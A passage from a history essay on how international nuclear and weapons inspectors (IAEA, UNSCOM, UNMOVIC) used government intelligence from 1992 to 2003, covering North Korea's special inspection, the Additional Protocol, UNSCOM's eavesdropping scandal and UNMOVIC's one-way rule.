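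North Korea refused. Blix replied in December that the IAEA was interested only in the space under the floor, and that a military label could not exempt a site if the agency had reason to think it relevant. In January 1993 his officials told the North Koreans that the agency could not rule out undeclared plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms" (a bomb takes kilograms).

At these January talks North Korea objected for the first time on record to the source of the agency's information. It said it would not open the two sites, partly because they were military and partly because the IAEA had used information from a third party. The agency's officials answered that their own samples, together with what North Korea had told them, had cast doubt on the declaration, so they could not ignore what they knew about the two sites. They relied on their own measurements to show that an explanation was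 needed, and used the outside information to decide where to look for it.

### The Board sees the pictures

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection of the two sites. He could not compel North Korea to accept it, because the safeguards agreement required the state's consent for extra access unless the Board of Governors decided that the access was "essential and urgent". Blix therefore had to persuade a board of 35 governments, few of which could check what intelligence agencies told them.

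The Board met on 22, 23 and 25 February. Demetrius recalls that its earlier meetings had consisted of statements and discussion, and that this was the first time the governors had to sit quietly through a presentation of the evidence against a particular state. The agency's staff reported the mismatches and showed satellite photographs, which at that time only intelligence agencies could supply. They showed a waste site at Yongbyon and then the same ground after someone had covered it with earth and grass and planted trees. Analysts could tell what the site was because it resembled a waste facility in Iraq that had also come from Russia. Demetrius does not date the presentation, but he says it won the Board's approval for the special inspection, which places it at the February meeting. The IAEA's official report does not mention the photographs.

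After also hearing from North Korea's representative, the Board declared in closed session, without a vote, that access to the two sites was essential and urgent.

The IAEA's own measurement probably did most to persuade the governors. Even a government that distrusted American intelligence and disregarded the photographs would still have had to explain why the plutonium and the waste did not match. The order of events also helped, because the discrepancy appeared in July 1992, before the agency asked to see either site. If the photographs had come first, North Korea could have claimed more plausibly that a hostile power had started the inquiry.

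It also helped that the governors all saw the same photographs together, because they did not have to rely on Blix or a friendly ambassador to tell them what the photographs contained. The United States had been much more guarded with its photographs of Iraq in 1991. This time it accepted that 35 governments would learn something about what its satellites could see.

However, the Board only had to agree that inspectors should look at two sites. That takes less evidence than finding that a state has hidden plutonium, and the same photographs might not have been enough to support such an accusation. After Iraq, the Board also had reason to be receptive to such evidence.

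### North Korea's answer

On 10 March North Korea put off a decision on receiving inspectors, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said in its statement that the United States had fabricated the "intelligence information" behind the request, and that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of an enemy. It also predicted that opening one military site would lead to a demand for the next.

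The charge of fabrication was weak, because the agency's samples had come from North Korea's own plant. The fear of spying was harder to dismiss, because North Korea was technically still at war with the United States, and the Americans would learn something from a visit to a military building even if every inspector behaved properly. On 19 March Blix offered to discuss ways to ease these security concerns without weakening the inspection, and in April the IAEA repeated that it was ready to protect any military aspects of the two sites. North Korea did not take up the offer.

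Withdrawal from the treaty required three months' notice, so the safeguards agreement still applied. On 1 April 1993 the Board found that North Korea was not complying with the agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council. The Board based the finding of non-compliance on North Korea's refusal to give access, so it did not have to decide whether the photographs showed a waste site, and the agency could defend the finding to any member without disclosing a secret source.

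The referral achieved less than the presentation had, and even with good evidence and a united Board, inspectors did not get under the floor. On 11 May the Security Council's Resolution 825 called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to go on consulting it, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). The confrontation worsened until 1994, when the former American president Jimmy Carter travelled to North Korea and negotiations produced a deal called the Agreed Framework. But the IAEA still could not do its safeguards work there properly. Its *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), written after North Korea had disabled the agency's monitoring equipment, reported the same problem.

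### The Additional Protocol

In December 1993 the IAEA's staff began a broad review of safeguards called Programme 93+2. They divided their proposals into measures the agency could take under its existing powers and those that required new powers. The first group included environmental sampling, the method that had caught North Korea. By the end of June 1997 inspectors had taken reference samples at eight uranium enrichment plants and 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material), according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). Later samples that differed from these would suggest undeclared work.

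The agency also began collecting published information and evaluating each country as a whole, with a committee of senior staff to review the results. Outside information became a regular part of safeguards, and the agency moved from auditing accounts towards judging states. Foreign Policy (2012) described renewed argument inside the IAEA over how it should reach such judgments.

Sixty-one states negotiated a model agreement for the second group of measures, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997. This agreement, known as the Additional Protocol, supplements a state's safeguards agreement, and each state decides whether to sign one. A state that signs must tell the IAEA much more about its nuclear industry and research, including its manufacture and export of specified equipment. The agency may question whether the declaration is correct and complete, and may visit many more kinds of location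 to check it. Rosenthal and colleagues report that 82 states had both agreements in force by 2007. For 47 of them, the agency could conclude that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Two provisions of the protocol address complaints like North Korea's. Under "managed access", a state may shield certain things from inspectors, such as commercial secrets or information that would help others to build nuclear weapons. The negotiators rejected "national security" and "classified information" as grounds for shielding because the terms were too vague. The state decides what falls within the permitted categories, but the shielding must not prevent activities that the IAEA decides it needs to carry out. The IAEA must also tell a state the results of any inquiry into a question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing them, though it does not necessarily have to reveal who prompted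 the inquiry.

### Rules for keeping secrets

Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information. The regime must cover how staff handle such information, their conditions of employment and what happens after a breach. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

The negotiators cared a good deal about this article, although Rosenthal and colleagues know of no case in which the agency had broken its earlier, vaguer duty of confidentiality. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws. South Korea proposed an independent commission to oversee the rules, and Brazil worried that inspectors who revealed confidential information after leaving the agency would be hard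 to prosecute. The agency's staff persuaded the negotiators to leave the detailed procedures out of the treaty so that the agency could update them.

Most of these states wanted the reform mainly to protect their own commercial secrets, since they were about to tell the IAEA far more about their industries. But the reform also gave intelligence better protection. Article 15 covers any confidential information that comes to the agency's knowledge, which is broad enough to include a satellite photograph from another government. The staff's review of the rules, which went to the Board early in 1997, was also meant to protect whatever went into the new country evaluations.

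The rules have not stopped every leak. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna has complained that Western media regularly publish the agency's reports before the Board meets to discuss them. These reports contain the agency's conclusions, which go to many governments. A supplier of intelligence would worry more about leaks of the raw intelligence behind them, but may reasonably wonder what else could get out when it sees the reports in the newspapers.

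### Does better protection bring in more intelligence?

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that it does. In their 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, they develop the theory further and use the term "incrimination benefit" for what a government often stands to gain by exposing another state's cheating. The government may also incur an adaptation cost, because those it is watching learn how it found out and change their behaviour. For example, after Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves dug up and the evidence scattered.

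A government faces a disclosure dilemma when publishing intelligence about another state's cheating would do both substantial good and substantial harm. It can publish the intelligence and lose the source, or stay silent and let the cheating continue. Removing the sensitive details does not help much, because governments have reasons to lie and few people believe an accusation without evidence. An international organisation that can keep secrets can receive the details privately, check them, and publish only its conclusions. The government then keeps its source, and other states get a judgment from a body with less reason to lie. Carnegie and Carson stress that an organisation has to earn a reputation for keeping secrets before this will work.

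To test the theory on the IAEA, they collected new data on governments' disclosures of intelligence to the agency and analysed all the nuclear proliferation cases. They conclude that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. According to the review *Briefly Noted* (2021), the book also examines other organisations, including war crimes tribunals and trade bodies, and what happened after reforms introduced or removed confidentiality systems.

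The nuclear case is hard to interpret because so much else changed in the same few years. The Additional Protocol and the stricter confidentiality rules came out of the same negotiation. By Carnegie and Carson's own reasoning, the rules made it less risky to give the IAEA a tip, while the protocol made a tip more useful by giving inspectors wider access. Either could have increased sharing. Iraq had also shown governments what happened when they kept their suspicions to themselves, and the British answer of 1991 suggests that some had learned this well before the rules changed.

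North Korea does not fit the simplest version of the theory. The IAEA received the satellite photographs and showed them to 35 governments four years before the Board approved Article 15. The supplier presumably thought North Korean plutonium important enough to justify the exposure. This still fits a theory in which governments weigh risks against benefits, but it means that strong protection is not always necessary. Protection probably matters more for an informant or a tapped telephone, which a supplier could lose permanently, than for a satellite whose existence is well known.

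The claim about suspected facilities is more doubtful. Environmental sampling made hidden work riskier whether or not any government shared intelligence, and inspectors in Iraq were themselves dismantling one of the largest secret programmes. Rockwood, who negotiated the protocol for the IAEA, recalls in *Model Additional Protocol* that South Africa was also on the agenda between 1991 and 1993, while Argentina and Brazil were negotiating full safeguards. These countries had political reasons for settling doubts about their nuclear work that had little to do with how the agency stored its files. A fall in the number of suspected facilities could also mean that states were building fewer of them, that inspectors had cleared some innocent ones, or that states had become better at hiding them.

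It is therefore reasonable to believe that better protection, which suppliers say they want, encouraged sharing. It is much harder to tell how much this protection reduced secret nuclear work.

Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives suppliers subtle influence. A confidentiality system cannot prevent suppliers from reporting selectively, and the secrecy makes the pattern harder for outsiders to see. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and *Briefly Noted* summarises their book as finding that this led the agency to scrutinise states such as Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan. Pakistan is an awkward example because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA has far fewer rights there. A fairer test would compare two states with the same obligations, one friendly to Washington and one not.

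Suppliers may also withhold intelligence for reasons that no confidentiality system can remove. In a separate article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by alarming the violators' rivals, so governments that want to preserve the rule sometimes stay silent. The IAEA's own swab sampling partly addresses this selectivity, because suppliers don't control the results. But inspectors can take swabs only in places they already know about and can enter.

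## Eavesdropping in Iraq and the end of UNSCOM, 1996–1999

While the IAEA was negotiating its new rules in Vienna, UNSCOM began to collect its own intelligence in Iraq, in addition to what governments gave it. From 1996 its inspectors recorded the radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces, and in March 1998 the United States took over the work. The *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* revealed this in January 1999. Two months later the *Post* reported a separate operation, in which American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera network and listened to the Iraqi army without telling the commission. Ekeus had approved the radio recordings, but he and his successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, denied knowing about the antennas.

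### Why inspectors pursued the president's guards

Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995 changed UNSCOM's priorities. According to TIME, he told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also guarded Saddam and his palaces, ran an elaborate system for hiding weapons from inspectors. Ewen Buchanan, a British official who joined UNSCOM that September, told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that Ekeus saw no way to get more out of Iraq without breaking this system.

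A ruler who hides illegal weapons presumably gives them to the people he already trusts to protect him. UNSCOM therefore could hardly investigate the concealment without also investigating Saddam's security. The guards used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs.

In 1996, UNSCOM carried out three inspections aimed at Iraq's concealment system. Attempts to enter Special Republican Guard sites led to standoffs in March and June. Ekeus then agreed with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, that Iraq would open every facility and UNSCOM would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. The Washington Institute reported that Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors.

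Ritter said that UNSCOM sometimes sent a team to a place where it knew that nothing was hidden, to see how the Iraqis would react and compare this with their behaviour elsewhere. This was a sensible way to study concealment, but to an Iraqi officer it would have looked like foreigners testing how quickly the president's guards reacted to an intrusion.

An incident in September 1997 shows how hard it was to separate the two subjects. Ritter described it in an interview for Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*. Diane Seaman, an American biologist leading a surprise inspection, went up the back stairs and met two men coming down with briefcases. They tried to bar the door and run, but Seaman got the briefcases. The papers had the letterhead of the Special Security Organization and mentioned "biological activity" and *Clostridium perfringens*, a bacterium Iraq had made into a weapon.

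Ritter and Seaman later led a night convoy towards the organisation's offices, in the presidential quarter of Baghdad. Guards aimed their guns at the inspectors and refused to let them through. Ritter thought the papers justified the visit. But the bacterium mentioned in them is also a common cause of food poisoning, so bodyguards might have had an innocent reason to test the president's meals for it.

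### The scanner operation

Most of the public detail about the radio recordings comes from a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas copied to an internet discussion list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* The article relied largely on unnamed American and UN officials, many of whom were defending their own conduct.

The eavesdropping was Ritter's idea. On a trip to Israel in 1995, he proposed that Israeli intelligence provide commercial radio scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry, and in 1996 Ekeus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions". The *Post* and TIME reported that Israel supplied the scanners, but Lynch (1999) reported in the *Boston Globe* article *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that the United States did.

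Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq in backpacks. They worked out which frequencies the security forces used and recorded conversations, including warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were on the way and orders to hide things. The inspectors could not understand the conversations at the time, so someone had to take the tapes by hand to Britain, Israel or the United States, where specialists decoded and translated them. UNSCOM learned how Iraq hid things, but too late to act on any particular warning or order.

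Ekeus told Lynch that the United Nations ran and controlled the programme. He also said that in early 1997 he had briefed members of the Security Council on the overlap between Iraq's weapons and its president's security, and had warned them that tracking weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam. If so, some governments on the Council knew about the risk two years before the scandal. It is unclear whether he also told them that inspectors were carrying scanners.

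Ritter said that his team had learned a great deal about presidential security but would "dump" any information about Saddam's personal safety. UNSCOM may well have done so with its own files, but it could not make the British, Israeli or American analysts who had listened to the tapes forget what they had heard.

### The American takeover

By the end of 1997 the arrangement was under strain. Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus that July, feared for inspectors' lives if Iraqi guards searched them and found recording equipment. TIME reported that the British had also grown tired of sifting through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless.

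In March 1998, officers of the American Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic listening devices concealed in ordinary-looking objects. The devices monitored only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. They sent what they picked up to the NSA by satellite.

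Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. Israel's interception service had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA sent back edited ones and withheld the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. Some UNSCOM officials believed the NSA was also delaying its translations to conceal how good the system was. They became so suspicious that American officials arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and see the raw material.

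American officials maintained that they had passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. The *Post* article in Klevnas points out that UNSCOM could not tell whether this was true, because Washington now controlled all the data. Inspectors had given up control over what was recorded and most of their access to the recordings, though the devices were still in Iraq under UNSCOM's name.

Ritter blamed Washington for this. He told Lynch that the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw their support, had "bullied" its way in, and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing by the time he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, citing his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. Ritter was not on the list of two, so UNSCOM may have received briefings that he didn't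 know about.

Another episode Ritter described to Frontline gives some support to his broader claim that American agencies disliked losing control of UNSCOM's intelligence. In September 1997 Israel told UNSCOM that Iraq was trying to buy a Romanian aerospace firm and missile guidance equipment. Ritter took the tip to the British, who introduced him to the head of Romanian intelligence. By his account, the American government then told Britain that it could not have an intelligence relationship with an American citizen unless the CIA controlled the relationship. The British refused to stop, because they were dealing with him as a UN official. He says the sale was stopped, but American interference ended the operation before inspectors could follow the purchase any further.

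Butler denied having handed any such function to the Americans and pointed out that Security Council resolutions allowed UNSCOM to accept help from every member state. His denial is hard to reconcile with the Clinton administration's. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the administration said it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request. Butler may have regarded the devices as help to UNSCOM that the Americans happened to operate. Even so, the United States was collecting the information under UNSCOM's cover.

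### Antennas in the camera network

UNSCOM also watched Iraqi factories through video cameras, and in 1996 it installed equipment to transmit the pictures to its headquarters in Baghdad. The *Post* reported on 2 March 1999 that the American technicians who installed and maintained this equipment were intelligence operatives. According to Springer's summary of the report in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they had hidden antennas in the equipment that could intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that at least two other technicians lent by the United States to run the cameras worked for the CIA.

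UNSCOM had not authorised this eavesdropping and received nothing from it. The antennas were also aimed at ordinary military communications, which had no particular connection with banned weapons. Intercepting these could not have been a by-product of the search for weapons, which is how the Americans explained what they had learned about Saddam's guards.

The evidence is weaker than for the scanners. The *Post* relied on documents and unnamed government employees, and the White House and State Department refused to comment directly. A White House spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether the commission had known. Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about the operation.

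Ritter's account partly supports this. He told Frontline that he had once found what he took to be American intelligence collection in Iraq under UNSCOM's cover, and he did not think Ekeus had approved it. By Ritter's account, he raised it with Duelfer, who said he could not talk about it and advised him to stop looking into it or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum and did not pursue the matter further. He would not confirm that this was the activity described in the *Post*'s report, and he acknowledged that he might have been wrong.

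Ritter also did not tell Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, of his suspicion, although he had spent years defending the commission's independence. He conceded that a true UN official might have told him and called his choice perhaps cowardly, but explained that he was "American, above all else".

### Inspectors on government payrolls

Ritter's position was common, because governments supplied UNSCOM's professional staff and paid their salaries. Buchanan, whose salary came from the British Foreign Office, said that only support staff such as secretaries and accountants were on the UN payroll. A visiting inspector received about $100 a day from the United Nations for local costs, while his army or ministry kept paying his salary. This let UNSCOM recruit quickly and obtain skills the United Nations did not have. As Ritter pointed out, only intelligence services employ people to interpret photographs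 from spy planes, so UNSCOM had to borrow them.

Borrowed staff undertook to report only to the chairman, which was supposed to keep them loyal. Ritter said that every inspector provided by a government privately briefed that government after going home, and that many academics and people from industry did too. He accused Russia of sending some inspectors solely to collect information, which Russian diplomats in Baghdad then passed to Aziz. He admitted that "you didn't mind it when the government's on your side." But American officials insisted that no American on the teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels.

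The CIA had a unit to help UNSCOM plan inspections, and some of its planners came from the agency's covert action branch. Ritter said they were good at operating in hostile territory and some also knew how to plan coups. Nine of them were on a team inspecting Special Republican Guard sites in Iraq in June 1996, when the United States was backing a plot against Saddam that depended on units of the same force.

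Iraqi intelligence had penetrated the plot, and an Iraqi official told Ritter that someone was using his team to support a coup. Ritter denied it at the time, and later said he had no direct evidence that the nine had done anything except UNSCOM's work. But he thought the Iraqis had reason to worry, because a CIA officer would follow new orders from his own government, whatever he had promised Ekeus.

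American officials acknowledged part of this in January 1999, when they told the *New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the teams. The newspaper, as quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*, reported that this gave the United States first-hand knowledge of the investigation and "a protected presence inside Baghdad".

The same divided loyalty affected Gateway, the four-government office in Bahrain that briefed and debriefed inspection teams. It was named after the stations the United States had set up in Frankfurt and Japan for inspectors going to the Soviet Union under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States paid for the office and kept control of it because the intelligence was sensitive. Before an inspection, Gateway's staff could show the team satellite pictures taken only hours earlier.

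Gateway was hardly a secret. It stood across a lagoon from the Iraqi embassy, and Ritter said that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors who passed through it told their governments, which told Iraq. Some officials were still reluctant to discuss it years later, which Ritter thought naive because everybody knew about the office. He also argued that refusing to acknowledge intelligence support implied that Iraq posed no special problem. The briefings are easy to defend, but the debriefings became harder to defend from 1996, because an inspector who had just visited a Special Republican Guard site could describe both the president's defences and any sign of hidden weapons.

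### Did inspections help to choose bombing targets?

In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing inspections. He withdrew his staff, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes called Operation Desert Fox. According to Arms Control Today, the first newspaper reports on the eavesdropping drew on sources in Annan's office and said that information from UNSCOM's study of concealment had helped Washington choose targets.

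The targets suggest that the strikes may have drawn on intelligence collected through UNSCOM. Lynch reported that they hit the Special Security Organization, the Republican Guard's headquarters and the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence, all of which UNSCOM had been studying. They also destroyed the home of Abid Hamid Makhmoud, who ran both the concealment system and Saddam's personal protection. Ritter described him as one of three people who knew where Saddam slept. American officials conceded to TIME that the NSA's devices had recorded information that could provide details on possible targets.

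But this shows only that the information was available. Lynch wrote that it remained unclear whether the Americans had used it, and none of these accounts traces a particular bomb to an intercept or an inspector's notes. A government that wanted to punish Iraq for hiding weapons would have targeted the organisations that hid them anyway. The United States also had its own satellites and did not need UNSCOM to find a large headquarters. It is more likely to have needed UNSCOM's information to find a private house, though there were other ways to learn a senior official's address.

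American officials played down what they had gained. One told TIME that the devices had helped "only moderately", and others told the *Post* that the material Washington kept had been of little value against the Iraqi government. They had an obvious motive to say so, but a few hidden devices could plausibly have added little to the United States' already enormous effort to watch Iraq. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that inspections may have contributed to the targeting.

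Inspectors had spent nearly three years examining the president's guards and had left the country on the eve of an attack. One of the main states supplying them with intelligence then bombed the guards' headquarters. Even without proof that the inspections had aided the bombing, Iraq had reason to suspect it, and any government in its position would have been reluctant to let the same inspectors return.

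### Why the defence failed

American officials argued that the recordings served UNSCOM's mandate and that everything else they picked up was a by-product. One official asked TIME whether the listeners were supposed to put their fingers in their ears. UN resolutions called on member states to help UNSCOM, including with intelligence. The officials also argued that Iraq had given its weapons to the president's bodyguards, and so had only itself to blame if a search for weapons exposed them.

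Ritter told Frontline that methods associated with espionage were lawful inspection work as long as the chairman was in charge and the people using them worked only for him. This is a fairly good defence of the scanners used in 1996 and 1997, since Ekeus approved them and the recordings concerned people whom UNSCOM had reason to suspect. The defence is weaker for the period after March 1998, when Washington decided who saw the results. By Ritter's test, the operation was then no longer clearly an inspection. The antennas in the camera network did not meet his test at all.

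The official denials were also narrower than they sounded. State Department spokesman James Rubin said that the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information in order to undermine the Iraqi government. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) noted that this did not exclude information that the Americans had collected to find weapons and then found useful for other purposes. The distinction mattered little to Iraq, because the United States openly wanted Saddam gone. Ritter thought UNSCOM's end began in March 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said, in his summary, that sanctions would stay until Saddam lost power, even if Iraq disarmed. That gave Iraq less reason to cooperate and more reason to fear what inspectors might learn.

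The denials became less believable as the accounts changed. American officials denied using intelligence gathered in connection with UNSCOM for American purposes until 7 January 1999, when they confirmed much of the operation. Newspapers reported that Annan had "convincing evidence" that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence, but his spokesman said he had no evidence of any kind. Butler declared that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. Eight weeks later the *Post* published its report on the antennas.

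UNSCOM's secrecy had already weakened its support. Ritter said that the commission stopped telling the Security Council exactly what it was looking for because it believed that France, Russia and China were passing information to Iraq. UNSCOM might say that it was investigating secret purchases, but could not say which ones. When Iraq called an inspection a provocation, the Council had no evidence to judge by. In 1993 the IAEA had shown its Board satellite photographs of North Korea and won the Board's support. UNSCOM instead asked the Council to trust it without such evidence, and in 1999 the eavesdropping gave members a reason to distrust it.

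The scandal was one of several causes of UNSCOM's end. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. Russia, France and China wanted the Council to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring, and Russia was angry that Butler's report had preceded the air strikes. Sources told Lippman and Goshko that Annan's staff wanted Butler out, and American officials suspected the staff of leaking the story for that reason. Ritter blamed American policy and Butler's reliance on Washington. He discounted Iraqi obstruction and the Council's weakness because UNSCOM had survived both for seven years. His explanation is too simple, since seven years of obstruction had also worn down the Council's patience.

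But the news agency IPS reported that the United States and Britain, the governments most likely to save the commission, could not press for a return to the old arrangements after the spying reports had damaged the inspectors' credibility. On 4 February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term. The Iraq Inquiry later found that the decision to replace UNSCOM reflected the allegations of partiality and spying.

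### The Amorim panel

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel under Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, to recommend how inspectors might return to Iraq. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. They included Smidovich, who had helped Ritter start the relationship with Israel, and Duelfer, one of the two people Washington had allowed to see the NSA's transcripts. The panel worked on technical recommendations and did not try to establish what had happened in the two eavesdropping operations.

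Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, sent the Council a report that was more favourable to UNSCOM than the commission's critics might have expected. The panel found that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes. It proposed combining the remaining disarmament work with a stronger monitoring system, in which inspectors would keep the right to go anywhere without notice. It also wanted inspectors to keep using intelligence from governments and other sources.

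The panel's main recommendation on intelligence was that the relationship with providers should be "one-way only". Inspectors should judge information strictly by its credibility and relevance to their mandate, and nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions. The panel also wanted clear procedures for receiving, storing and giving access to sensitive material. It expected governments to share more if they trusted the inspectors' security.

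This one-way rule would have forbidden much of what UNSCOM had done openly with its suppliers, such as the debriefings at Gateway. It would also have made the scanner operation very difficult, because UNSCOM could not decode the tapes without giving them to a government. The panel's one exception was dialogue with a supplier to clarify information and refine an assessment. An exception like this is necessary because an inspector may need to ask which of two buildings a tip refers to. But the supplier learns something from the question, and a long enough dialogue could become an exchange of information.

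A one-way rule would not have stopped the hidden antennas, because the technicians never asked UNSCOM for anything. The panel's proposals on staff and equipment were more relevant. It wanted the United Nations to employ more inspectors directly, limit its use of staff lent free of charge by governments, and make all of them sign enforceable agreements. It also wanted inspectors to buy monitoring technology independently, have specifications for every device they installed in Iraq, including the power units, and have qualified people maintain the equipment. The panel also saw advantages in inspectors being able to interpret aerial photographs themselves.

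The American government welcomed the plan for intrusive monitoring, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Butler did not attend when Amorim presented the findings to the Council. IPS reported that UN officials said nobody had blocked him but that he was "not invited". The Council took until December to agree on Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

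## UNMOVIC's one-way rule and the forged Niger documents, 2000–2003

The Security Council was divided over creating UNMOVIC. Resolution 1284 passed on 17 December 1999 by 11 votes to none, but China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). Blix became chairman the following March and had to win the trust of three permanent members that had not voted for his commission, and of Iraq, which refused to let inspectors in until September 2002.

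In 2010, Blix told Britain's Iraq Inquiry how he had used intelligence. He had a record to defend, and he knew by then that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991. But the inquiry also published British intelligence notes from early 2003, so readers can check parts of his account against them.

### What Blix changed

UNSCOM had borrowed its professional staff from governments, which kept paying them. *UN Resolution 1284* made UNMOVIC's inspectors international civil servants and asked for recruits from as many parts of the world as possible. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids such civil servants to take instructions from any government. Blix hired his inspectors on UN contracts. They could still talk to their old ministries, but the ministries could no longer recall them at will or hold up their salaries.

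Inspectors now travelled to Iraq through Cyprus and no longer stopped at Gateway in Bahrain. Blix particularly disliked the debriefings at Gateway. He told the inquiry that the IAEA had not used it, but Kay remembered going there.

UNMOVIC still received satellite images from the United States and France, but it also bought its own from commercial companies, which had not been possible in the 1990s. It employed analysts to interpret them, so inspectors had images that no government had selected for them. Blix also proposed adding French and Russian aircraft and German drones to the American U-2 flights. Iraq accepted the flights in February 2003, and Blix thought Iraq found an international operation less humiliating than an American one.

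Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, both adopted the Amorim panel's one-way rule. They would gladly accept information and suggestions of sites to visit, but, as Blix put it, "the traffic is one way". His mandate came from the Security Council, not from the CIA or the British government, so those who supplied information would learn the results when he reported to the Council.

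In practice Blix was less strict. He admitted to the inquiry that he thought UNMOVIC had "probably told those who gave us the intelligence" what inspectors had found, and he considered this reasonable. Telling a government whether its tip was right reveals much less than a debriefing about everything an inspector saw, as long as the answer covers only the tip. But Blix's "probably" suggests that UNMOVIC had no fixed procedure for deciding what to tell governments or for recording it.

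The one-way rule could only govern what UNMOVIC gave out deliberately, and governments also got information in other ways. Blix had to show important documents to a College of Commissioners, an advisory board with members from several countries. In March 2003 the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, and the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, obtained his list of unresolved disarmament questions through their countries' commissioners, a day or two before the rest of the Council saw it. At about the same time, an American official showed Blix photographs of an Iraqi drone and of a device that Washington suspected was for spreading chemical weapons. Inspectors already knew about both and thought them insignificant. The official refused to say where the photographs came from, and Blix assumed that someone was leaking to the United States.

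It is hard to tell whether these changes made Iraq more cooperative. Iraq had often shut UNSCOM out, but it never denied UNMOVIC access, and the worst delay Blix remembered was about a quarter of an hour at one of Saddam's palaces. He thought UNSCOM's "Rambo" style had caused some of the earlier resistance, but he agreed that American military pressure had brought Iraq to admit inspectors and later to cooperate more actively. UNMOVIC's good access is therefore only weak evidence that the one-way rule helped.

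### The case for answering the supplier

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group led by the physicist David Albright, called it short-sighted to cut off the flow of information from inspectors to governments. An intelligence agency that learns a source has repeatedly been wrong can stop relying on it, correct its assessment and send inspectors a better tip. A government will be more willing to share information if it sees inspectors using it properly, and can prosecute an exporter if it learns that smuggled equipment has turned up in Iraq. The institute wrote that such exchanges had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s. It accepted that governments must not give inspectors intelligence missions outside their mandate, and it supported Blix's efforts to keep the inspectors impartial.

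After the war, Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar case in *WMD and the United Nations* (Mathews 2004). She asked for an established two-way channel with feedback at both ends, protection against misuse by the supplying governments or the accused state, and rules that inspectors would not have to invent from day to day. She thought American analysts had missed much that inspectors knew. UNSCOM had discovered in 1991 that Iraq's nerve gas soon lost its strength because Iraqi chemists could not stabilise it, yet the United States still treated those weapons as a threat 12 years later. Inspectors who had visited the sites said that the vehicles Powell described to the Council in February 2003 as decontamination trucks were water trucks.

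Albright's institute and Mathews are right that feedback improves accuracy, because an intelligence agency cannot judge its sources if it never learns whether their tips were correct. But they say little about how a two-way channel looks to the accused state. The institute wanted a "controlled procedure", but UNSCOM's chairmen had also believed that they controlled their exchanges with intelligence agencies. Blix saw that it matters who receives the inspectors' findings. The supplier can learn from a report to the whole Council whether its tip was good, and the accused state can read the same report. This works when the finding is an empty building, but not when it is the name of a smuggler whom a government wants to arrest. Inspectors need some way to discuss such findings privately.

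Blix and his critics disagreed less than it seemed, since he did give some feedback and they accepted limits on it. Mathews's strongest point against him is her demand for settled rules, because an inspector's informal answer is harder to defend later than one given under a published procedure. Her example of the trucks supports her case less well, because the inspectors said they had tried to tell American officials what the vehicles were, so feedback had been given and had made no difference.

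### What the tips produced

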